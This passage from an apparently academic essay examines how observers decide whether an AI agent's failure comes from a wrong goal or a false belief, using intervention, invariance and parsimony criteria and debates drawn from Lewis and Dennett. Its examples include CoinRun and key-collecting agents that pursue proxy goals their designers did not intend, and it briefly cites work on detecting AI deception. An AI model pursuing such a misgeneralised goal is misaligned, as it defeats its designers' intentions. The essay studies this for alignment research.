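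Calling one component the reward therefore requires a further assumption. Without one, an observer could label almost the whole network as the planner and a single constant signal as the reward, which is the first degenerate pair again. Reversing signs causes a similar problem. A commenter in the forum discussion *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions* describes a chess program that searches for the move with the highest reward, and another that negates the reward and searches for the lowest. The two programs' code differs, but they play identically, and it would be strange to say that the second is trying to lose.

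An observer could sensibly require that whatever counts as a reward should change more slowly than whatever counts as a belief, and that changing the reward should send the agent competently towards a new target. But Mini and colleagues could often redirect their maze-solving mouse by changing a single activation, which seemed to record where the cheese was. Under the second requirement alone, that activation would count as part of the mouse's goal, although it looks more like a belief.

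## Cases where the three criteria agree and disagree

The degenerate pairs arise only because the observer may choose any planner. If the observer fixes the planner and makes a few other assumptions, all three criteria lead to the same goal.

### Conditions for agreement

Suppose that an agent and its observer meet four conditions:

1. The agent does nearly as well as possible at some goal in every environment of the class.
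2. Its beliefs about those environments are true, including its beliefs about whatever the experimenter changes.
3. The environments are varied. If two possible goals could ever lead to different behaviour, at least one environment in the class offers no course of action that is nearly best for both.
4. The observer fixes the list of possible goals in advance, and the agent's real goal is on it.

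If a rival to the real goal could lead to different behaviour, then by the third condition some environment separates the two. The agent does well there by its real goal and therefore badly by the rival, so the rival fails the invariance requirement. An experimenter who creates that environment by changing a familiar one is running an intervention test, and only the real goal predicts the agent's response.

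Applying the parsimony requirement gives the same answer but takes more observed moves, because the rival goal may have a shorter description. Suppose the agent has four possible moves, chooses the best one for its real goal 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others. When the best move differs between the two goals, describing the agent's move takes about 4 more bits on average with the rival than with the real goal. About ten such moves would cancel the advantage of a rival that was 40 bits shorter to state.

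Observing behaviour cannot distinguish between goals that always lead to the same behaviour. Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same best policies in every environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that an observer only needs to find which group of equivalent reward functions the agent's belongs to, because any member of that group perfectly predicts the agent's behaviour in new tasks.

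Each criterion depends most on a different condition. An intervention test depends on the agent knowing about the change, and it misleads when the agent doesn't, as with the mouse whose cheese has moved. The invariance requirement depends on variation between environments, because it can't distinguish the goal "far end" from "cell 7" if every corridor has seven cells. The parsimony requirement depends on a fixed language, because an observer who may add words can give almost any goal a short description.

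The third condition also has to separate a goal from the steps towards it. Suppose someone saves money to buy a house, and saving affects the purchase only through their bank balance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure, this person must appear at least as goal-directed towards the balance as towards the house. To tell the two goals apart, an observer needs a situation where a larger balance no longer helps the person buy the house, such as when it is no longer for sale. Someone who wanted only the house would then stop saving.

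These criteria are hard to apply to a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we can usually guess an animal's goals: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. For a language model, the obvious candidate is reducing its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises), but the paper argues that this is probably too abstract to work as a psychological goal. Beliefs, like goals, can be described in more or less detail. In an example from the same paper, someone arrives at the office and realises that their keycard is at home, but it is unclear whether they believe it is on the bed.

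### Verdicts on five systems

The next table applies the criteria to five systems that break at least one of the conditions. Its second column uses Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test.

| System | Intervention test | Invariance requirement | Parsimony requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network after training | Not an agent | Wants to win, if the rules stay the same | Wants to win |
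| Rock that blocks a pipe | Not an agent | Either every goal passes or "block the pipe" fails | Device, unless the observer looks only at how well it fits |
| Thermostat | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers | Wants the room at the set temperature, if the heater works normally | Tie between agent and device |
| CoinRun network | Two agents, one or none, depending on the stage and the level of detail | No single goal for actor and critic | Actor: "move right" or a reflex; critic: needs its own description |
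| Agent that changes its target | Agent, if it adapts while pursuing each target | No single fixed target | Agent with a changing goal |

### The frozen network and the rock

After training, AlphaGo's policy network no longer learns, so it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. An observer using either of the other criteria would say that its goal is to win.

Much of this disagreement is about which environments to include. Suppose someone changes the software so that a stone played on the left of the board lands on the right. A player who wanted to win and knew about the change would mirror every move. The network cannot detect the change, so it would choose moves as before and presumably lose. If the class of environments includes mirrored games and the planner knows about the change, "win" fails the invariance requirement too.

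The parsimony requirement still favours the goal of winning, because "it wants to win and believes that stones land where it plays them" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. On this description, losing the mirrored game is a capability failure. That seems the most sensible of the three verdicts, since nothing about the change suggests that the network ever had a different goal.

The rock in Kenton and colleagues' example blocks a pipe by accident. Whether it passes the invariance requirement depends on what the observer counts as its action. If its action is its size, blocking a wider pipe would take a bigger rock, so the goal of blocking the pipe fails the requirement. If the rock has no actions to choose between, lying still is the best it can do for any goal, so every goal passes. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point with a "cheese-craving stone", which replaces the mouse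 in the grid. Because the stone can't move, it never misses a chance to get the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids this result by giving a score of 0 for any goal that the system cannot affect.

### The thermostat and its designers

The thermostat's rule and its supposed goal are about equally short, and they predict the same behaviour in an ordinary room. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would therefore still think so after watching the thermostat there for a year.

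Reversing the heater so that it cools the room would distinguish the rule from the agent description. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches the heater on and the room gets colder. The rule predicts this, but an agent that wanted a warm room and knew about the reversal would leave the heater off. The agent description still fits if it includes a false belief that the heater warms the room, but it is then longer than the rule.

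If we count the designers as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, how we classify the cold room depends on what the designers knew. The thermostat alone has no goal to get wrong. If its designers wanted a warm room and nobody had told them about the heater, the larger system had the right goal but a false belief, so this is a capability failure. If they knew and left the wiring alone to save money, it looks more like a goal failure, even though the thermostat is the same in both cases.

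A tie like this one is easy to miss if the observer's list of goals is too short. In one of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle turned whenever it faced a wall. It scored 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent, where lower is better. They remark that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but that it seems to lose its agency when described by a simple rule. However, the only goals they compared with the rule were to reach one of the four balloons. The result shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, but they did not test the goal of avoiding walls.

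### Two outputs in one network

When the wall was passable, the CoinRun network's actor kept moving right, but its critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so no single goal explains both outputs.

Kenton and colleagues treat a simplified actor and critic as two agents during training, when both can still adapt. The actor's goal is to choose the action that the critic rates most highly, and the critic's goal is to make its ratings match the reward that follows. If actions began to lead to different states, the critic would change its ratings, and the actor would change only because the ratings had. A diagram that leaves out the critic and keeps only actions, states and rewards shows one agent, whose goal is the reward. They accept this as an accurate but less detailed description. For CoinRun, the single agent would be the training process, and its goal would be the coin.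 Once training ends, there is no agent, because neither the actor nor the critic adapts.

They also describe a mistaken diagram in which the critic is the only agent. An analyst using it would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, even though the actor does so with every move.

The two outputs can at least rule out one version of the coin reading. If the network wanted the coin and the critic's estimate were its belief about where the coin is, it should have stayed by the wall or, as Langosco and colleagues note, returned there after passing through. It did neither. A defender of the coin reading can still say that the actor has a separate belief that coins are as far right as possible. The network would then have two conflicting beliefs about the same coin, and the description would have to include both.

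### An agent that changes its target

The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It fails the invariance requirement if its goal must be a single balloon, but under the parsimony requirement it counts as an agent that can switch goals.

The switch makes the description longer, but not by much. In Orseau and colleagues' method, the probability of a switch at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), and the new goal is then drawn from the four balloons. Switching to a particular balloon at step 20 therefore adds

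ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4

points to the score. Even so, allowing switches improved the agent score by about 62 points overall. An agent that changed its mind every few steps would soon use up such a saving, which is why the method recognises agents only if their switches are rare.

An intervention test would give a different result here, because the experimenters scripted the triangle's moves. If someone had moved the second balloon halfway through, the triangle would have kept going to the old spot. As with the thermostat, only the people who set it up could have made it adapt. If a real system had produced the path and had followed the balloon when it moved, the intervention test and the parsimony requirement would both classify it as an agent.

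Even then, the turn might reflect a new belief rather than a new goal. Someone who sets off for one shop and turns towards another may have remembered that the first is closed.

An apparent change of goal may come from valuing several things at once. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it needed a key to open each chest and received a reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A single goal that values keys highly and chests a little fits its behaviour in both settings, so we need not suppose that it wanted chests in training and keys in the test.

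However, the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, which were displayed in the top right corner of the screen. A well-informed agent that wanted keys would not do this. Explaining the behaviour requires both a wrong goal and a false belief, so classifying it as only a goal failure or only a capability failure would be incomplete.

### Two objections to compression

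Orseau and colleagues treat a system as an agent if a goal *compresses* its behaviour, or makes it shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues make two objections to this approach. The first is that some behaviour is too simple to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two actions, one bit describes everything it does, and stating a goal can hardly take less.

A defender can accept this and reply that nobody should be confident about a system that has done so little. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their score as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and note that larger decision problems can provide more evidence. The top score for one choice between two actions is 0.69, which means that the goal predicts the choice twice as well as guessing. For twenty such choices, the top score is 13.9, which means that the goal predicts them about a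 million times as well. But the score only compares the goal with guessing, and a simple reflex might predict the same twenty choices.

The second, more serious objection is that compression takes into account only what the system actually does, so an observer might mistake the rock for an agent. Suppose the rock could have had any of 1,000 widths, so that stating its width takes about 10 bits. If the observer already knows the pipe's width and naming the goal "block this pipe" takes 4 bits, the goal saves 6 bits and makes the agent description 64 times more probable.

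The saving may come from how the observer found the rock. Someone who inspected 1,000 rocks and reported the one that fitted would need another 10 bits to say which rock it was, which would cancel the saving. But this reply doesn't help if the observer found only one rock and it happened to fit.

A better reply is to add the rock's behaviour in other pipes to the data. "It stays the same size" describes what happens in every pipe, while "it blocks the pipe" is wrong about the wider ones and needs extra bits to correct each mistake. MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of their measure is that a score may not hold outside the situations in which it was computed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They think a similar change, including behaviour under interventions, may fix this, but they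 leave it to future work.

This answers the objection by making compression depend on interventions for its data. The dependence is mutual, because Kenton and colleagues' test has a weakness that measures of prediction avoid. Their method needs to know which variables are *mechanisms*, meaning settings that determine how the other variables behave, and MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which variables these are. Their example is a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. The side can be treated as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism to which its policy adapts. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the second version, although MacDermott and colleagues regard the two as essentially the same model. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives both versions the same score.

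### Whether one criterion should come first

Interventions have a strong claim to priority because they produce evidence that the other criteria can only interpret. For example, someone had to let the actor through the end wall to find out what it does on the other side, which measuring the parsimony of descriptions could not have revealed.

Any finite set of test results fits countless goals. For example, the goal "go right in the levels tested so far and get coins in all the others" fits every result. We reject this goal because it is needlessly complicated. Without some preference for simplicity, we could not use results from tested levels to predict what the system will do in new ones. In this sense, everyone who draws a conclusion from an intervention test is using the parsimony requirement.

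That argument supports choosing the simpler description only when the descriptions predict different things that we could still observe. It gives no reason to choose the shorter of "it wants the end of the level" and "it wants the coin and always believes the coin is at the end", because both predict the same behavior in every level where the belief stays the same.

The argument for the invariance requirement starts from the purpose of attributing goals, which is to predict what an agent will do when its environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in people's past behaviour may not hold after a change of policy, because people change how they decide. For example, people who save because pensions are low may save less once pensions rise. A forecaster could predict this by knowing what they were saving for, but not from their past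 savings alone. Cao and colleagues conclude that in many applications the observer needs the agent's actual reward, not just some reward that fits its behaviour, because only the actual reward supports valid predictions in a changed environment.

If prediction is the purpose, the effects of repairs are worth predicting too. Those two accounts of the CoinRun agent disagree about what would happen if someone corrected only the agent's belief about the coin, so a class of environments that includes such corrections would be a better test than any number of new levels. But it is hard to correct a belief without changing anything else, as the attempts to inform language models showed.

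None of the three criteria can replace the others, but they needn't count equally when they conflict. A parsimony difference of a few bits can reverse when the observer changes the description language, while a recorded response to an intervention stays the same. It therefore makes sense to give the response more weight, provided separate evidence shows that the system registered the change. AlphaGo's network could not register that the board was mirrored, so its defeat would be little evidence about its goal. The CoinRun agent kept going right after it passed the wall, even though its position was visible on the screen, which is strong evidence against the wall as the actor's goal. Running past a moved coin is weaker evidence against the coin, since the studies of the network's internal features found no reliable sign that it recognises coins in unfamiliar places.

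## Whether the verdict still depends on the observer

Someone who knew how the CoinRun agent would act in every possible level would still have to decide which goals to compare, which levels to include and what the agent ought to have noticed. The weak claim is that a verdict of goal failure or capability failure depends on such choices, but is a matter of fact once the observer has stated them. The strong claim is that two observers who know everything about a system can give opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

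Speed depends on the observer in the weak sense. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Two people who report these figures do not disagree, and each can work out the other's answer. The strong claim is that in some disputes about goals, observers give conflicting answers to the same question and nothing makes one answer better.

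### The argument for relativity

The argument that the verdict depends on the observer has three premises:

1. Every criterion needs something from the observer. An intervention test needs a list of variables, the invariance requirement needs a class of environments, and the parsimony requirement needs a language in which to measure length. All three need a model of the agent's rationality.
2. No criterion supplies what it needs.
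3. Some acceptable choices reverse the verdict.

If these premises are true, they establish only the weak claim. The strong claim needs a fourth premise, that nothing else makes one of the acceptable choices better than the others.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a similar argument about whether a system is an agent at all. It says that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer must make a separate commitment to judge each condition, and the paper calls these four commitments a *reference frame*. For example, an observer may count a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, an observer can treat a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers. If the early layers of the CoinRun network fail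 to register the coin, an agent consisting of only the last few layers never receives any sign of it.

The paper calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which would supply the fourth premise. But its argument shows only that the observer needs a frame, not that any frame would do. It leaves open which principles for choosing one are defensible.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest. The objection works against the strong claim but not the weak one, because something can depend on a frame and still be objective, as a train's speed relative to the ground is. The proposal also requires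 a choice, because someone has to decide where a system ends before classifying it.

Orseau and colleagues say that whether something is an agent or a device depends on the observer, but their method fits the weak claim. They replace the human observer with a mechanical one whose initial weights are fixed, so anyone can check the calculation, even if they would have chosen other weights.

### Choosing variables

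Kenton and colleagues accept the first premise for their own method. If an observer leaves out the variable that an agent cares about but includes the variables that directly influence it, the method labels those variables as goals instead. In their example of the mouse on the ice, an observer who left out the cheese would conclude that the mouse's goal was to be in a particular place. This does not support the strong claim, because the observer has made a mistake that adding the cheese would correct.

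A better test is a case where two observers use different variables but neither leaves anything out. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends a result showing that two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests there is no single correct set.

Suppose an agent in a corridor with a coin always goes to the far end. One observer records the positions of the coin and the far end, while another records the coin's position and its distance from the far end. Each can calculate the other's numbers. The coin starts in cell 3 and the corridor ends at cell 7, so the distance is 4. Each observer then moves the coin to cell 5 and keeps their other variable the same.

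| Observer's other variable | Coin | Far end | Distance | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the far end | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Distance from coin to far end | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The first observer reports that moving the coin made no difference, and the second reports that it sent the agent two cells farther. Both are right, because they carried out different interventions, and either could have predicted both results. The question "does the agent respond to the coin?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what stays the same when the coin moves, and then it has exactly one, as the weak claim predicts.

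The second premise is only partly true. Trying to intervene on a variable can show that it is unsuitable, as *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* argues for total cholesterol. The "salience" of a coin could prove unsuitable in the same way.

*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* reports James Woodward's argument that choosing variables is a scientific problem and not only a philosophical one. Woodward accepts that the choice depends on the purpose of the inquiry, but argues that once the purpose is clear, the system determines which variables serve it. In the corridor, a researcher who wants to know what the coin does has good reason to move it and leave everything else alone. The paper itself proposes justifying the choice by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. This describes realistically how researchers work,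 but those limits can change while the system stays the same.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, is less optimistic that the theory of interventions can be used to choose the right level of detail. She worries, among other things, that it can favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. "The agent does what its training led it to do" is true on every reading of the CoinRun agent, so it does not help us choose between them.

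### What more evidence can settle

More evidence can make the observer's initial choices less important. In the method of Orseau and colleagues, suppose that *d*\* is the rule that correctly describes a system and *w* is the weight the observer gives it in advance. The observer's mixture *M* includes this rule, so

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *w* · *d*\*(*y* | *x*).

Taking logarithms shows that encoding the system's actions with the mixture takes at most log₂(1/*w*) more bits than encoding them with the correct rule, regardless of the number of actions. If the correct rule is 20 bits long in one observer's language, that observer uses at most 20 extra bits in total, which averages to at most 0.002 bits per move over 10,000 moves. For an observer whose language makes the rule 50 bits long, the limit is 50 extra bits. Over a long sequence, both will on average predict almost as well as someone who knew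 the rule from the start.

Two observers can agree on predictions but disagree about goals. When two observers compared the lengths of explanations of the CoinRun agent, the first favoured the explanation that its goal was the end of the level by 1,024 to 1. The second favoured the explanation that its goal was the coin and it had a false belief by 4 to 1. More moves of the same kind would not change these odds.

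Suppose researchers correct the agent's supposed belief about the coin, and it starts going to coins. If each of these moves is 16 times more probable on the coin explanation than on the alternative, then after five moves the first observer considers the coin explanation 1,024 times more probable than the alternative, and the second about four million times. They agree on the verdict despite their different starting points.

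### Charity and natural properties

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about people. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, traces David Lewis's work on it to a 1974 paper, "Radical Interpretation", written in response to Donald Davidson. Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks how we could work out his beliefs and desires and what his words mean. Like the observers in the strong claim, we would have all the facts and still need to interpret them.

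Lewis answers partly with a principle of charity, by which we interpret Karl as believing and wanting what someone in his position reasonably would. This rules out absurd interpretations, such as that a chess player wants to win but deliberately chooses the worst moves.

The principle of charity supports conflicting verdicts on the CoinRun agent. If we are charitable about its beliefs, we assume it notices a coin in plain view, so running past the coin is a goal failure. If we are charitable about its desires, we assume it wants what its training rewarded, so it must have failed to recognise the coin, which is a capability failure. The principle does not specify which kind of charity should come first.

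Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", because Karl is not a unique being and we can learn about him from others of his kind. Similarly, if some pattern of activity leads most CoinRun agents to coins, we might interpret it as a sign of a coin even in an agent that runs past the coin. But the relevant kind could be only agents trained with the coin always at the end, or it could also include agents trained with coins in many places, and these groups might support different interpretations.

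Lewis also introduced the idea of *natural* properties in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Natural properties reflect real similarities between things. "Green" is more natural than "grue", an invented property that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that Lewis came to prefer interpretations that refer to natural properties, as well as requiring that they fit the facts.

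If some properties are objectively more natural than others, an observer can be wrong to attribute a goal even when it fits all the behaviour. For example, the goal "go right in the levels tested so far and get coins in all the others" is artificial in the same way as grue. This would count against the strong claim, since some interpretations would be objectively better than others.

However, *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* notes that the distinction between natural and other properties is more or less primitive, so people who disagree about it may have no further test to settle it. "Coin" and "end of the level" also seem about equally natural, and "yellow" may be more natural than either. Scholars also disagree about what Lewis wanted natural properties to do, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the orthodox account.

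### Two good interpretations of the same behaviour

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between treating beliefs as structures in the brain and treating them as fictions. He illustrates it with images made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with random noise added. Describing an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. If describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits, the image contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that this description saves no bits.

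Dennett sees beliefs and desires as real patterns in what people do. But two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Jones might use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern that makes fewer errors because it captures some of what Jones considers noise. Both could make money by betting on the next data point, and Jones might even earn more, because a simpler pattern allows more bets.

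Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. On that view, only the weak claim is true. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can make different predictions. If Jones and Brown both interpret Ella, Brown may be right about a life-or-death decision and wrong about whether she orders steak or lobster. Suppose each is right about equally often, and neither can find a way to improve by studying the other's successes. According to Dennett, there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes what Ella really believes, which is a version of the strong claim.

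The same thing could happen with the CoinRun agent. Suppose "it wants to go right" and "it wants coins but rarely recognises them" each predict 95% of its paths and fail in different levels. An observer who accepted the first explanation would treat an occasional detour to a coin as noise, and an observer who accepted the second would treat it as noise when the agent missed a coin it should have recognised. By Dennett's standard both patterns could be real, even though the first implies a goal failure and the second a capability failure.

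But Jones and Brown ignore facts that could improve their predictions. Dennett accepts that a detailed enough physical description would predict Ella's decision, and says that interpreters leave out the details because they would take far too much work to use. Researchers can run a small network on any level, so they do not need either interpretation to predict its path. They may still want an interpretation to decide what to repair, and two interpretations that predict equally well may not be equally useful for that.

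Dennett also thinks that some interpretations are simply wrong. We can refute one by showing that its defender has to attribute increasingly contrived beliefs to the agent to explain the facts, for example that Ella thought a gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Someone who has to attribute a new false belief to the agent after every test to save the coin reading is in much the same position.

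### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples show that the observer has to make choices, but most of the examples do not support the stronger claim that no measure is objective.

In the grid with no cheese, we can't infer anything about what the mouse wants from the score of 0. But the score isn't subjective, because everyone who uses the measure gets the same one. Adding some cheese would make the test informative.

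In another example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole then looks the same as one moving at random. They argue that whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how we model the situation and what we mean by affecting an outcome.

If the goal is only to end up in the black hole, going left and going right are equally good. The measure therefore assigns each a probability of one half and gives a score of 0, even if the mouse always goes left. If arriving sooner is better, the score may differ, but the observer is then testing for a different goal. The score is determined once the observer has specified the goal and the possible outcomes.

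The argument about how finely to specify a goal is more successful. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in less than a certain time. We can always add another detail to the goal, and any finite set of tests will leave some details undecided.

Many of these details do not affect the verdict. The CoinRun agent has the wrong goal whether it wants the end wall or the far right of the level. It does matter whether the agent wants any coin or only coins beside the end wall. The reward was for touching the coin wherever it was, so an agent that wants only coins beside the wall has the wrong goal. That verdict depends on what the designers intended, not on who is observing the agent. But if the designers had never considered such a case and their instructions did not cover it, there might be no fact about which goal they intended, and observers could reasonably disagree.

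Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each respond to what the other does. Calculating the best behaviour for both quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits how well we can measure the goals of interacting systems, but a quantity that is hard to calculate need not depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

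### Goals as internal causes

A realist can reply that goals are internal states that cause behaviour, not patterns in it. The readings of the CoinRun agent would then be competing hypotheses about what happens inside the network, and an observer could choose the wrong one. Dennett attributes a similar view of beliefs to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that they are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain.

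To use this reply, someone has to find the relevant states. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this may be impossible because different systems can produce the same goal in different ways. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but the program did no better than chance.

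The experiment is weak evidence for its conclusion that goals are not directly encoded in networks. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same thing, so goals are difficult to identify from raw weights. Comparing all the networks' outputs on the same inputs would probably have been an easier way to tell the tasks apart.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined a model's activity instead of its weights, but the grid layout that the researchers decoded from GPT-OSS-20B still depended on their method and timing. In 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear decoder identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, while a linear one identified 39.1%. Overall accuracy also fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it. An observer who wants to know how the model represented the grid when it chose a move therefore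 has to choose a decoding method and a moment.

Researchers can check these choices by measuring how well the decoded grid accounts for the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal in the decoded grid, compared with 86.9% in the real one. The paper suggests that the decoded grid may have fit slightly worse because the researchers had to reduce a vague representation to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded grids accounted for more moves than the real one, but this also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

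A realist also requires the decoded picture to cause the model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Altering single layers at the positions used for decoding had no effect. The decoded picture may therefore be a by-product of the model's processing rather than the belief it acts on. Other researchers who repeat this experiment should get the same result whatever they think about goals.

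Researchers who find a state that causes the behaviour still have to say what it represents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Suppose a network likewise goes to whatever activates its yellow detector, and that only coins were yellow in training. When it goes to a yellow gem, one observer says that it wants yellow things, which is a goal failure. Another says that it wants coins and has mistaken the gem for one, which is a capability failure. Both observers know exactly how the network works, but nothing in it distinguishes a coin from any other yellow object, so the strong claim is plausible here.

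The claim that the verdict depends on the observer is less plausible for a system that can discover and correct its mistakes, because its corrections give observers more evidence about what it was looking for. A person who wanted a coin and picked up a yellow button would put it down again. If a network turned away from the yellow gem once it was close enough to detect the gem's shape, this would suggest that it had used yellow as a sign of something else.

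### Letting the repair decide

Goal failures and capability failures can need different repairs, so observers could reach a verdict by testing which repair works. They would check whether the intended behaviour returns when they correct only the agent's information, and whether it returns when they change only its values.

| Correcting the information works | Changing the values works | Verdict |
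|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Capability failure |
| No | Yes | Goal failure |
| No | No | Perhaps both, if the two repairs work together |
| Yes | Yes | Undecided |

This proposal gives the classification a purpose and makes the question answerable by experiment, as Woodward recommends for choosing variables. In the first two rows, observers who agree on what counts as each repair will reach the same verdict, but the last row is harder to settle.

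Suppose an agent goes to a coin only if the coin attracts it more than the right-hand end does, and the right-hand end has an attraction of 1. The coin's attraction is how strongly the agent detects it multiplied by how much the agent values it. If these are 0.4 and 2, the attraction is 0.8 and the agent runs past the coin. Doubling either number raises the attraction to 1.6, so either repair makes the agent go to the coin. One observer can therefore blame perception and another can blame the goal, even though they agree about everything the agent will do before and after each repair.

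A specification could settle the verdict. If the designers had intended a detection strength of 0.8 and a value of 2, only the agent's perception would be faulty. But nobody specifies such numbers for a trained network, and the network may not have a definite detection strength or value. In many networks, doubling one layer's output and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it leaves the behaviour unchanged. The observer's choice of where perception ends then determines how much of the attraction counts as detection and how much as value.

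The two repairs may still have different effects elsewhere. Better detection could help the agent find coins in unfamiliar scenery, while valuing coins more could make it run through lava to reach them. Engineers can test both repairs in the levels where they expect to use the agent and choose the one that works better, even if they never agree which fault caused the original failure.
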